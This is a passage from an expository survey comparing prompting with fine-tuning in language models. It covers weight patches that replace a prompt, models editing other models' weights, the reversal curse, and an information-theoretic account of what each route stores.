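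They therefore added a new parameter, a matrix $B$, to the running total that linear attention computes:

$$y = \Big(B + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{input}} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q, \qquad B = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{prompt}} v_j k_j^{\top}$$

For the two pairs in the regression example, $B$ is 1, which equals the fast weight after both pairs. The same $B$ works for all queries because the context affects linear attention only through this sum.

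The conversion also works in deeper models with several forms of linearised attention. Each token must attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so that the prompt's keys and values don't depend on the query that follows. The model should encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, because removing the prompt shifts every later token to an earlier position. If the layer divides by a total, that total also needs a stored correction. The algorithm runs the prompt through the model once and saves the new parameters at each layer.

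Chen and colleagues tested the method on sequences of letters that include five trigger letters. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same letter. If "x" follows the first "a", for example, "x" must follow every later "a". A 12-layer model with linear attention predicted the letters after the triggers with 99.95% accuracy with the prompt and 2.23% without it. After conversion, it scored 99.95% without the prompt.

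They also tried GPT-2, which uses softmax attention, after approximating the softmax with a linearised version. Without the prompt, the model's raw output scores differed from the prompted model's by 16.56%, and the conversion reduced the difference only to 9.17%. The converted model still kept some information from the prompt. One prompt stated that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. Given only "He is the CEO of", the converted model continued with Microsoft, while the original model continued with a cryptocurrency exchange.

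Supporters of the temporary-change view can point to linear attention as a real case in which a prompt equals one fixed weight change. But Chen and colleagues also note that adding $B$ is the same as starting the layer's running total at the value it would have after reading the prompt. On the fixed-rule view, the conversion therefore just saves the machine's state and loads it later. The matrix is the same in either case, which supports the view that parameters and context differ only in degree. Whether to call it a state or a parameter seems to depend on whether the layer just computed it or loaded it from a file.

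Softmax attention has an exact counterpart to $B$ in the prompt's key-value cache. The cache does not depend on the query, and a copy of it reproduces the prompt's effect on every query that follows. If trained prefixes count as parameters, a saved cache could count too, and every prompt would then have an exact fixed replacement. But unlike $B$, the cache grows with the prompt and leaves the existing weights unchanged. The hard question is whether a fixed-size change to those weights can reproduce the prompt's effect.

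### Fitting a patch to a sample of queries

Dherin and colleagues looked for an approximate answer with the least-squares method used for the three queries above. For a context and a calibration set of 1 to 100 queries, they computed the exact update for each query and found the single matrix closest to all the updates. They then tested this matrix on 100 other queries.

With few calibration queries, the patch fitted those queries much better than new ones. With more queries, the gap narrowed and the patched model's outputs on new queries approached those of the model with the context. The test was easy because it used a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The correct answer to such a problem is a fixed weight times the query's input, so a linear patch suits it unusually well.

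Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, took the method to a working language model, the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Their patch has two parts, which they call a thought vector and a thought matrix. The vector is the average shift over $n$ sample activations. The matrix is

$$M = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W\delta_i\, a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

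For the three queries in the example, the two sums are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives the compromise found above.

In a deep model, a small error in one layer changes what the next layer receives. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore patch the layers in order. At each layer, they compare the attention output of the original model, run with the instruction, to that of the patched model, run without it. They compute a patch that reduces the difference, then move to the next layer. They also scale down each step and penalise large matrices to keep the patch from fitting its sample too closely.

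| Task | Original model with the context | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a made-up dictionary with 8 entries | 100% | 99% |
| Look up a made-up dictionary with 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

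The arithmetic patches needed only ten examples. In another test, the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely. The patch reduced the share of toxic text from 90.5% to 6.2%, close to the instruction's 6.7%, but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference answers.

The patch stored a dictionary of 32 invented entries with 91% accuracy, yet it did worst on capitals, which the model must already have known to answer without being told them. These scores fit poorly with what one might expect, that a patch would handle instructions well and new facts badly because an instruction only has to select something the model can already do. However, accuracy on the dictionary fell significantly when the researchers asked for an entry using a different template from the one they had used to compute the patch.

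For some instructions, one fixed weight change therefore has nearly the same effect on this model as the prompt, so the temporary-change view is roughly true of them. How closely the effects match depends on the task, and we can't predict this from the theorem about implicit updates.

### Training a model to answer as if it had the prompt

*Context distillation* is an older method that does not use the theorem. It trains a model without the context to give the outputs it would have given with it. If $W$ is the original set of weights and $W'$ the new one, the training minimises the average, over a set of queries, of

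$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\, p_W(\cdot \mid C, q) \;\big\|\; p_{W'}(\cdot \mid q) \,\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. This method matches only outputs, so it can use every layer and nonlinear function in the network, and the linearity condition for a single matrix does not limit it. However, nothing guarantees a match on queries outside the training set, and each new context needs its own round of training, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) calls too slow for interactive use. That paper instead trains one general mapping from contexts to weights in advance.

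Several recent methods combine distillation with the algebra of implicit updates. Jukić and Šnajder start from the linear-attention result that worked examples act like one fixed matrix applied to the query vector. They train a small adapter to act as that matrix, using the answers of a copy of the model that has the examples in its context. According to Skianis and Likas, In-Context Compilation, a 2026 method by Michael Merzin and colleagues, skips the training and uses a formula to write the shift in activations into the weights.

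Errors that build up with depth are a common problem. In *SADA*, Gao, Wang and colleagues studied methods that turn a prompt into temporary adapter weights, and found that in the deeper layers the adapted model's internal vectors diverged sharply from those of the model with the full context. *PatchKV* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps a compressed key-value cache and adds a weight patch. The patch is fitted by least squares to a set of reference queries, with a penalty on large changes. The prompt is then stored partly in the cache and partly in the weights. This is easier to describe on the view that the two differ in degree than on either of the other views.

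All of these methods copy the *effect* of a context. Training on the words of the context is simpler but works much less well. In *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict short invented statements, such as "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483", by temporarily changing some of their weights. They then removed the statement and asked for the code. Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly 1.5% of the time, and it was never right when asked what information it had just been told.

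Wang and colleagues think this happens partly because ordinary training doesn't mark a text as context to separate it from the model's general knowledge. So they trained the model to produce each statement after a random identifier. At test time, they put the identifier in the prompt with an instruction to treat the matching text as earlier conversation. Accuracy rose to 75.6% on the code and 98.0% on what the model had just been told.

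The improved method still needs a short prompt, so the weight change does not replace the context by itself. This also shows that storing a text in the weights is not enough to make the model treat it as something said earlier in the conversation. Anyone who thinks parameters and context differ only in degree would have to add this treatment to the list of differences, alongside how long a memory lasts and how widely it applies.

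### Weight changes written by frontier models

The most direct comparison of prompts, fine-tuning and fixed weight changes comes from an experiment in which other language models made the fixed changes. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that a frontier model can read another network's weights and edit them without gradient descent, which they call *weight-space programming*. Skianis and Likas later used this technique, in November 2026, to make a small model do a task with no examples in its prompt.

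The small model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights. The six tasks were giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, translating into French, doubling a number, and adding 7 to a number. The editors were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Each editor received 16 examples and could read and overwrite any weight, but it could run the small model only 50 times and could not compute gradients. The researchers told the editors nothing about in-context learning or task vectors. They repeated each task with three different sets of examples, for a total of 18 runs per editor.

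| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with unfinished runs | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, original weights | 0.3% | – | None |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | – | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4.4 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| LoRA | 87.9% | – | 22 million |
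| Full fine-tuning | 86.5% | – | 494 million |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | – | 494 million |
| Rank-one fine-tuning of one matrix | 88.2% | – | 4.4 million |
| Scripted rank-one implicit update | 12.8% | – | 8.7 million |

One small, fixed weight change can match the accuracy of a prompt with 16 examples. None of the differences between the editors and the prompt or the fine-tuning methods remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

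The editors' main accuracy figures leave out runs in which the editor used up its turns. Opus 5.5 finished only 14 of its 18 runs, and when the researchers scored the other four as they stood, its average fell below that of every fine-tuning method. Counting unfinished runs raises Fable 5.1's average slightly, though one of those runs left a model that added 7 with 99.3% accuracy but whose perplexity on ordinary text had risen from 17 to 873. Gemini needed 150 turns, while the others had 80; with 80, it finished one run in six.

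The editors in the main experiment also used their existing knowledge of the tasks, so the weight changes that replaced the prompt included some information that the prompt did not contain. In about half of the runs that the researchers checked, the editor added examples from its own knowledge, and for some tasks these covered nearly all the hidden test inputs. When the rules limited the editors to the 16 examples, Gemini scored 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for the fine-tuning methods. Fable 5.1, tested on one set of examples, scored 79.5%.

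### What the editors wrote

In 89 of 138 runs (64%), the editor's main strategy was to measure the small model's task vector and write it into the weights. A language model made this classification from the editors' explanations, and no human checked it, but the weights support it. Of the 87 finished updates the researchers examined directly, 49 recognisably added a vector through an MLP, and this vector typically pointed in almost the same direction as the measured task vector (a cosine of 0.96).

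In the sparsest updates, the editor repurposed a few nearly unused units of an MLP. It set each unit's input weights so that the unit responded to the end of a prompt in the test format ("Input:" and a word, then "Output:"), and set the output weights to the task vector. The unit then adds the vector at the end of such a prompt and does almost nothing on ordinary text.

This fits the condition for static patches, since a task vector is roughly the same for every query and a fixed change can supply it. A script that wrote in the task vector by the same method, without a language model adjusting it, did well on opposites, capitals and past tenses (82% to 90%) but scored 38% on translation and almost zero on arithmetic. For the harder tasks, the editors often found another method. In one past-tense run, Fable 5.1 found a wording that the original model already answered correctly, then changed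 the weights so that the test format had the same effect as that wording.

The 12.8% for the scripted implicit update looks like strong evidence against static patches based on Dherin and colleagues' theorem. It is weaker than it looks. The script averaged the exact updates for 16 queries and applied the result to two matrices in one layer, whereas the theorem requires changes in every layer. Averaging is also a poor compromise. In the example with three queries, the average of the smallest patches is

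$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2/3 \\ 1/2 & 1/6 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1/2), only half of what the context would add. Its total squared error is about twice that of the least-squares matrix. Skianis and Likas acknowledge that a better version might do better, and they did not test Mazzawi and colleagues' method or In-Context Compilation. A rank-one change to a single matrix reached 88.2% when gradient descent chose it, so the low rank of the update was not what held the script back.

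An edited model can match a prompted model's accuracy and still give different answers. Edited models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 83% to 87% of test items, and fine-tuned models did so on 81% to 83%. Where the prompted model was wrong, edited models repeated its mistake only 12% to 20% of the time. A strong form of the temporary-change view would need the edit to replace the prompt exactly, and these rates are too low for that. They also provide no evidence that writing in the task vector imitates a prompt much more closely than ordinary fine-tuning does.

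A fixed weight change can sometimes replace an instruction as well. On school mathematics problems, the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 40.8% to 59.0%. Weight changes based on 16 worked solutions raised it to 59.1% without the phrase. Adding the phrase to an edited model's prompt made almost no further difference, as would be expected if the edit already had the same effect. However, the original model scored 67.4% with the 16 solutions in its prompt.

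### New wordings and second tasks

The weight changes worked mainly for the format the editors had been told about. When the researchers replaced "Input:" and "Output:" with "Q:" and "A:", accuracy fell to 13% for the models edited by Fable 5.1 and to 31% for those edited by Opus 5.5. Fine-tuned models fell less, to between 48% and 62%. The original model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%.

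GPT-6 Astra did better when the researchers told it that four wordings would count. Its average over the four rose from 32% to 78%, while its score on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. The gain did not carry over to five further wordings it had not been told about, on which its models scored 20.9% and fine-tuned models scored between 17% and 30%. Prompted models scored 79.9%, but they had an advantage because the researchers rewrote the 16 examples in each new wording. A fairer test of whether one weight change can replace one prompt would have kept the examples in their old wording and changed only the query.

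The problem persisted in larger models. Fable 5.1's changes to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model altered at most 0.001% of the weights and scored within a few points of the prompt, but they scored about 2% in the question-and-answer format.

These failures complicate the idea that weights differ from context by applying more widely. Fine-tuning changes the weights for every later input, but a change can still have a very narrow effect. An edited unit that responds only to "Input:" and "Output:" stays in the model permanently, yet it helps with fewer queries than a prompt that lasts for one conversation. If parameters and context differ in degree, then how long a change lasts and how widely it helps must be separate scales.

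Static changes are also hard to combine. Skianis and Likas added together pairs of changes for different tasks, each of which worked alone. In nine of eleven cases, accuracy on one of the two tasks fell below 8%. The units responded to the format, which both tasks shared, so both changes became active for every query. In another run, Gemini added a change for capitals to a model that already had one for opposites. The earlier change was intact in the weights, but accuracy on opposites fell from 90.5% to zero because the model processed every query as a question about a country.

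The original model handled the same pairs of tasks with 91.0% accuracy when all 32 examples were in its prompt, unmarked and mixed together. Gemini, as the editor, could match this only when the researchers told it about the earlier task and gave it the examples again. It then found the old change, adjusted it so that it no longer responded to the new task's inputs, and reached 91.7%. A model with the examples in its prompt uses its fixed weights to select the relevant ones for each query, while an editor making a static change has to build that selection into the weights beforehand.

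## Do a prompt and a fine-tune teach a model the same thing?

A model can usually restate a fact from its prompt in reverse order and combine it with other facts, but a model fine-tuned on the same fact often can't, even when it repeats the fact perfectly in the original order. Fine-tuning does better when there is far more data than the context window can hold, and when the task is to continue a pattern from many examples.

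A prompt and a fine-tune usually give a model different abilities, which suggests that a prompt isn't simply a short-lived fine-tune. Researchers can remove much of the difference by changing the training text or what the model has to predict, so the difference doesn't come only from whether the information is in the model's parameters or its context.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The best-known difference is the *reversal curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One group of 30 facts always put the name first and another group always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The largest model then answered questions in both orders:

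| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description from the name-first group, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The result was the same for other model sizes and training settings. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt.

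Berglund and colleagues also tried *prompt tuning* on a small Llama model. Like prefix tuning, it applies gradient descent to extra vectors instead of the weights. The model still failed on reversed questions, which suggests that the failure comes from learning a fact by gradient descent, whether the trained numbers are weights or extra vectors.

### The same information by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a more systematic comparison. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same training documents either in its context or through fine-tuning. The facts were invented, so the model could not have met them in pre-training. There were four sets:

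- the invented celebrities, with 3,600 training examples
- 100 comparisons in nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the test was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp
- 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", where the model had to pick the right conclusion from six statements
- 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships but nonsense names

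The articles might state that "gruds" (dogs) are a type of "abmes" (mammals), and elsewhere that abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded). The tests covered reversals (abmes include gruds), syllogisms (gruds are rony), and categories for which the articles gave only one fact, the parent category. The researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it.

| Test | Documents in context | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
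|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed celebrity facts | Nearly perfect | Near zero | About as good as context |
| Reversed nonsense comparisons | Somewhat better than fine-tuning | Weakest | Strongest |
| Simple syllogisms | Much better than fine-tuning | Above chance | Better still overall |
| Reversals and syllogisms from the articles | Better than fine-tuning | Some success | Often better than context |
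| Categories with one known fact | Barely better than fine-tuning | Poor | Still difficult |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than guessing, which would be right one time in four. The fine-tuned model picked names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the description was. It had learned from word order as well as from the facts.

For the last column, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training data in context and write out what followed from it. They used one prompt to get rephrasings and reversals of single sentences, and another, which included the whole training set, to get conclusions that connected one document with the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original documents and these inferences together. The inferences added nothing that the documents did not already imply, but including them closed most of the gap. A model can therefore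 store these conclusions in its weights, but ordinary fine-tuning on the documents doesn't produce them.

On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did better after fine-tuning than with the articles in context. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words greatly reduced the in-context score. Fine-tuned models also got some reversals right when the fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to connect eagles with birds.

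### Why the order matters

A fast-weight matrix shows how a memory can work in only one direction. Multiplying it by a key $k$ retrieves the value $v$ stored there, but multiplying it by $v$ gives $v\,(k \cdot v)$, which is zero if $k$ and $v$ are at right angles. A prompt keeps both the name and the description in the cache, where attention can match the question against either one.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed attention doesn't learn to reverse facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". When asked who Bob's wife is, the trained model gives Alice the same score as every other wife. Their remedy is to add training sentences that seem useless, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

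A simplified case with one couple shows why this helps. Let the columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob, and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob:

$$\text{forward fact only: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{with identity sentences: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The identity sentences put the ones on the diagonal, and $x$ is the reverse link from Bob to Alice. In this type of model, gradient descent favours the matrix with the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure of size that tends to be smaller for simple patterns. The norm falls from about 2.24 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so the simplest matrix that fits the training data includes the reverse link. In the full model, a separate vector for "wife" or "husband" helps decide between the two names.

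A pretrained model with a billion parameters scored about 50% on reversed questions after fine-tuning with identity sentences, compared with almost zero without them. The training data contained no reversed facts. This is strong evidence that storing facts in weights does not make the reversal curse inevitable.

Other remedies change the direction of prediction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their reversals. Diffusion language models fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. One such model avoided the reversal curse at every amount of training data tested in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026)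 explains how training in one direction can help in the other, but its theory does not predict the accuracy of reversed answers.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had overcome the curse. They trained BERT, which reads in both directions, to fill in masked words. They also trained Gemma 3 to complete a passage after reading a version of it with words masked. Most facts appeared in both orders, but the test facts appeared only forwards. On the invented celebrities, BERT reversed 86.4% of the test facts and Gemma 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero when the training never made the models predict the name from the description.

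The two directions still did not seem to share one representation. The models' activations for a fact and its reversal were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably tell that pair from some pairs of different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the two directions separately, though the probe could have missed a nonlinear link. Two models can therefore answer the same reversed question even if they learned the fact differently.

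### Bringing stored facts back into the context

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning persists in a newer model. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on similar invented facts. The model still failed to reverse the celebrity facts, even with 16 attempts at each question.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to think before answering, rewarding only correct answers. On syllogisms, the thinking model did about as well as one with the documents in context, because it could recall one fact, write it down, recall another and combine them. Pure reversals remained much harder. Asked who had swum with the Kraken, the model recalled one celebrity after another and checked each description against the question. This works only if the model produces the right name and recognises it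 as the answer, so accuracy on a single attempt was low, well below the in-context score.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on a second set of invented facts, without training them further in thinking or adding inferences. The thinking model did about as well on these as on the first set. The model trained on added inferences for the first set had learned those particular conclusions but not how to draw new ones, since it did no better on the second set than a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

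*Latent learning* (2025) describes a related remedy. Models could use past experiences more flexibly when a retrieval system put the relevant ones back into the context. Both remedies make information from training more useful by bringing it into the context.

### Patterns with many examples

Reversals and syllogisms test whether a model can use information in a new form. Fine-tuning looks better when the test uses new cases of the same kind as the examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow exact grammatical rules. They gave 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters the same strings, both in a prompt and through fine-tuning, and measured how often each model gave a new correct string a higher probability than a string with one mistake. Guessing would score 0.5.

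After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With at most 32 strings in context, model families averaged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. In most models, fine-tuning also scored higher when both methods used the same number of strings. Among languages with altered rules, the two methods did about equally well only on those closest to the original.

Some of the gap came from the tokens used to write the language. Keeping the grammar but replacing its symbols with tokens that are rare in pre-training text made in-context learning much worse and hardly affected fine-tuning. The two methods also learned the language in increasingly different ways. Strings that were difficult for a model after fine-tuning tended to be difficult for it in context too, but this correlation usually weakened as the number of examples grew.

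### One equation for both routes

Leon Chlon and Julie Huang, in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (October 2026), give an exact formula for how much either route helps. They measure help in bits. An answer to which a model gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so raising the probability from 1/8 to 1/2 saves two bits. Let $Q$ be the correct answer to a new query, and $Z$ the memory the model builds from the data. $Z$ is the cache for a prompt and the new weights for a fine-tune. The average saving is

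$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bits saved}] = \underbrace{I(Q; Z)}_{\text{bits stored}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Q \,\|\, p_0)}_{\text{prior repair}} - \text{decoding loss}$$

The first term is the information the memory contains about the answer. Prior repair corrects the model's general expectations. Here $P_Q$ is how often each answer occurs, and $p_0$ is the model's prediction without the data. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction possible from that memory.

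Suppose a firm is equally likely to have moved to any of four addresses. Before seeing any data, a model gives each a probability of 1/8 and spreads the other half over addresses the firm would never use. A document that gives the new address provides two bits to store, and moving the misplaced half onto the four possible addresses saves one more. If the model then gives the right address a probability of only 1/2, it saves two of these three bits and loses the third in decoding.

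A prompt that lists the four addresses without marking the correct one can save at most one bit, and all of that saving is prior repair. Sewon Min and colleagues found that examples with random labels help, and Chlon and Huang explain this finding the same way. Such examples show the model which labels and what format to expect.

The formula also gives a way to describe the reversal curse. Someone with a fine-tuned model that can describe every celebrity could find the director of "A Journey Through Time" by asking about each name in turn. The weights therefore contain the necessary bits, and the model loses them in decoding. A related formula shows how much training on data $D$ helps with $Q$:

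$$r = \frac{g_Q \cdot g_D}{g_D \cdot g_D}$$

Here $g_Q$ and $g_D$ are the gradients for the query and the training data. If $r$ is 0.2, each bit saved on the training data saves 0.2 bits on the query. Chlon and Huang give a fact and its reversal as a case where the gradients are at right angles, so $r$ starts at zero.

The main formula holds for any model, including an untrained one, because its proof only splits a logarithm into three parts. We can't use it to predict whether prompting or fine-tuning will work better without measuring its terms.

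### When fine-tuning overtakes the cache

Chlon and Huang measured the terms in a three-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights, trained to do linear regression in context. They compared the model's cache, which held the last 8 or 16 examples, with fine-tuning on between 4 and 1,024 examples of a new task, and measured how many bits each saved on a further block of 16 examples.

While all the examples fitted in the window, the cache saved 2.7 to 7.0 bits more than fine-tuning. Every fine-tuning schedule tested in this range made the model worse, so the best choice was to leave the weights alone. With more examples, the cache's saving stopped growing because it could not keep the older ones. Fine-tuning saved 0.9 bits with 32 examples and 10.7 with 1,024, close to the maximum possible average saving of 11.5. It overtook the 8-example cache at 128 examples and the 16-example cache at 256,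 in both cases 16 times as many examples as the window held.

The better method varied in other settings too. TabPFN, a transformer that reads a table's rows in its context, predicted new rows better than a standard method trained on the same 128 rows. On predicting the air pressure on wings, a trained network clearly beat an in-context method when both had 128 designs to learn from. With 32 designs, the in-context method did better in two of three runs.

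However, GPT-2 models fine-tuned on four passages of Shakespeare predicted new passages better than GPT-2 with the same four in its context, even though all four fitted in the window. The fine-tuned models' advantage was 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, which means they gave the correct tokens roughly 27% to 46% more probability on average. GPT-2's cache still contained the passages, so the gap must be decoding loss. Chlon and Huang attribute it to prior repair that the model could have made from its context but didn't. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a stronger model might make better use of the same passages.

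Their formula also limits how closely a fixed weight change can imitate a context. Let $D$ be the content of the context, $S$ the fixed state that replaces it and $\hat{Y}$ the answers the model gives to $K$ queries with the context. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{context}, j} \,\|\, p_{S, j}\big) \;\ge\; I(\hat{Y}; D) - I(D; S)$$

The left side is the total mismatch between the two sets of predictions. If the answers reveal 100 bits about the context and the state stores only 60, this total is at least 40 bits. The state can be a fine-tune, an adapter or a static patch.

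When GPT-2 read one of 4,096 possible tables of facts, its answers contained 5.14 bits of information about which table it had read. A single 16-bit weight can store that much. Static patches for short prompts therefore fail on reworded queries because it is hard to write a change that the model can use, not because there is too little space.

### What lasts and what gets disturbed

A context can outlast its conversation if software saves the cache or puts the old text into the next prompt. How long it lasts is therefore partly an engineering choice, although a saved context takes up space in the window each time the model uses it.

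A fine-tune lasts without taking up that space, but it can interfere with what the model already knows. Chlon and Huang point out that a full fine-tune has no new space to write in. If $D_0$ is the pre-training data, $D$ the new data and $\theta$ the final set of $P$ weights with $b$ bits each, then

$$I(\theta; D) + I(\theta; D_0) \le bP$$

as long as the two sets of data are independent. New and old information share one budget. This does not mean that every fine-tune overwrites something, since the weights may have room to spare. A prompt leaves the weights intact, but its contents can still interfere with one another. In a network that reconstructs shapes from sampled points, adding eight groups of points that missed an important feature nearly doubled the number of bits needed to describe that feature. Lampinen and colleagues also found that longer contexts caused interference, so for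 their largest datasets they gave the model only an eighth of the documents.

Fine-tuning can also damage in-context learning, depending on how it is done. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on translation and other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models worse than the originals at translating a sentence when the prompt contained a very similar example. Training with randomly chosen examples in the prompt did not prevent this, because the models learned to ignore the examples. Training with only similar examples made the models more likely to copy from the prompt whether or not the example fitted. Training with a mixture of similar and random examples avoided both problems.

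### Agents that learn from experience

The two routes can also work together. In November 2026, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested this in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model working as an agent. It attempted 109 tasks, one after another, in four environments: fixing a Python library, organising files through apps, making measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. An attempt counted towards the agent's score only if the agent had not yet learned from that task.

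For in-context learning, the researchers replayed earlier attempts and their results to the model. The best version kept successful attempts until it ran out of space for them. To change the model's weights, they trained a LoRA adapter with either GRPO or SDPO. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, makes an attempt's actions more likely if its reward is above average. SDPO, a form of self-distillation, trains the model to match a copy of itself that has also seen a successful attempt or feedback.

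| How the agent adapted | Python library | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

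Most of the improvement came from context. Adding GRPO to the best context method raised the average by only 2.2 points, which is small given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, and it lowered the score on the apps. Still, GRPO raised the average under all four ways of choosing what to keep in context, by up to 6.3 points. GRPO without context did slightly better than the best context method only on the database, which had twice as many tasks as any other environment. This fits the pattern of fine-tuning catching up as data accumulates.

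The agents' behaviour shows that they learned different things from context and from GRPO. With past attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking up how the apps and the code worked. It also skipped checks it still needed, and increasingly submitted database corrections without running a query first. Adding GRPO restored many of the checks but not the unnecessary lookups. When the task was to split an electricity bill between housemates, the agent with context alone inspected the final result in 6% of attempts and succeeded in 10 out of 16. With GRPO as well, it inspected the result in 44% and succeeded every time.

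GRPO changed the weights instead of the context, but it also learned from the rewards in a different way, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the weights. SDPO changed the same kind of adapter as GRPO and often made the agent worse, so the learning method mattered at least as much as whether the weights changed.

### Which differences run deep

A difference between prompts and fine-tuning is deep if it would remain under any window length, training method or data format. The point at which fine-tuning overtakes the cache fails this test, because it moved when Chlon and Huang doubled the window. The reversal curse in its original form also fails, because identity sentences and masked training both reduce it. Prompt tuning can produce the curse without changing any of the model's original weights. The weak in-context scores on nonsense names and rare tokens depend mostly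 on data format.

The timing of inference is a harder case, because a model can work out what follows from a fact in its context after seeing the question, while fine-tuning has to prepare the weights before the question is known. Better training can prepare them for reversals, and a thinking model can recall facts and reason from them later, but it does so by writing them into its context.

The clearest deep difference between fine-tuning and prompting is what each can change. Fine-tuning can alter how a model uses every later prompt. This can help, as when GRPO restored an agent's checks, or hurt, as when translation training made similar examples less useful. A prompt can change how the model treats the text that follows it, but the next conversation starts from the same weights as before. This supports the fixed-rule view's distinction between changing a machine's table and changing its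 state. It also limits the temporary-change view. The weight change that matches a prompt's effect generally differs from the one that ordinary training on the prompt's text would produce.

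## Are prompting and fine-tuning two kinds of belief change?

A prompt and a fine-tune can lead a model to the same new answer, so the answer alone does not show which produced it. A model that takes a false claim from its prompt often drops the claim when a user challenges it, and loses it when the prompt is removed. A model trained on thousands of documents that assume the claim tends to defend it.

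This shows that models hold some claims more firmly, or for longer, than others. It does not yet show that prompting and fine-tuning are different kinds of belief change, since people's beliefs also vary in firmness. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but for this comparison it is enough that models sometimes behave as if they did.

### Can a model with frozen weights change its mind?

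The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is not a belief if it cannot change in response to evidence. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, she reasons that a state is a belief only if its holder ought to change it when strong counter-evidence appears, and that someone ought to do something only if they can.

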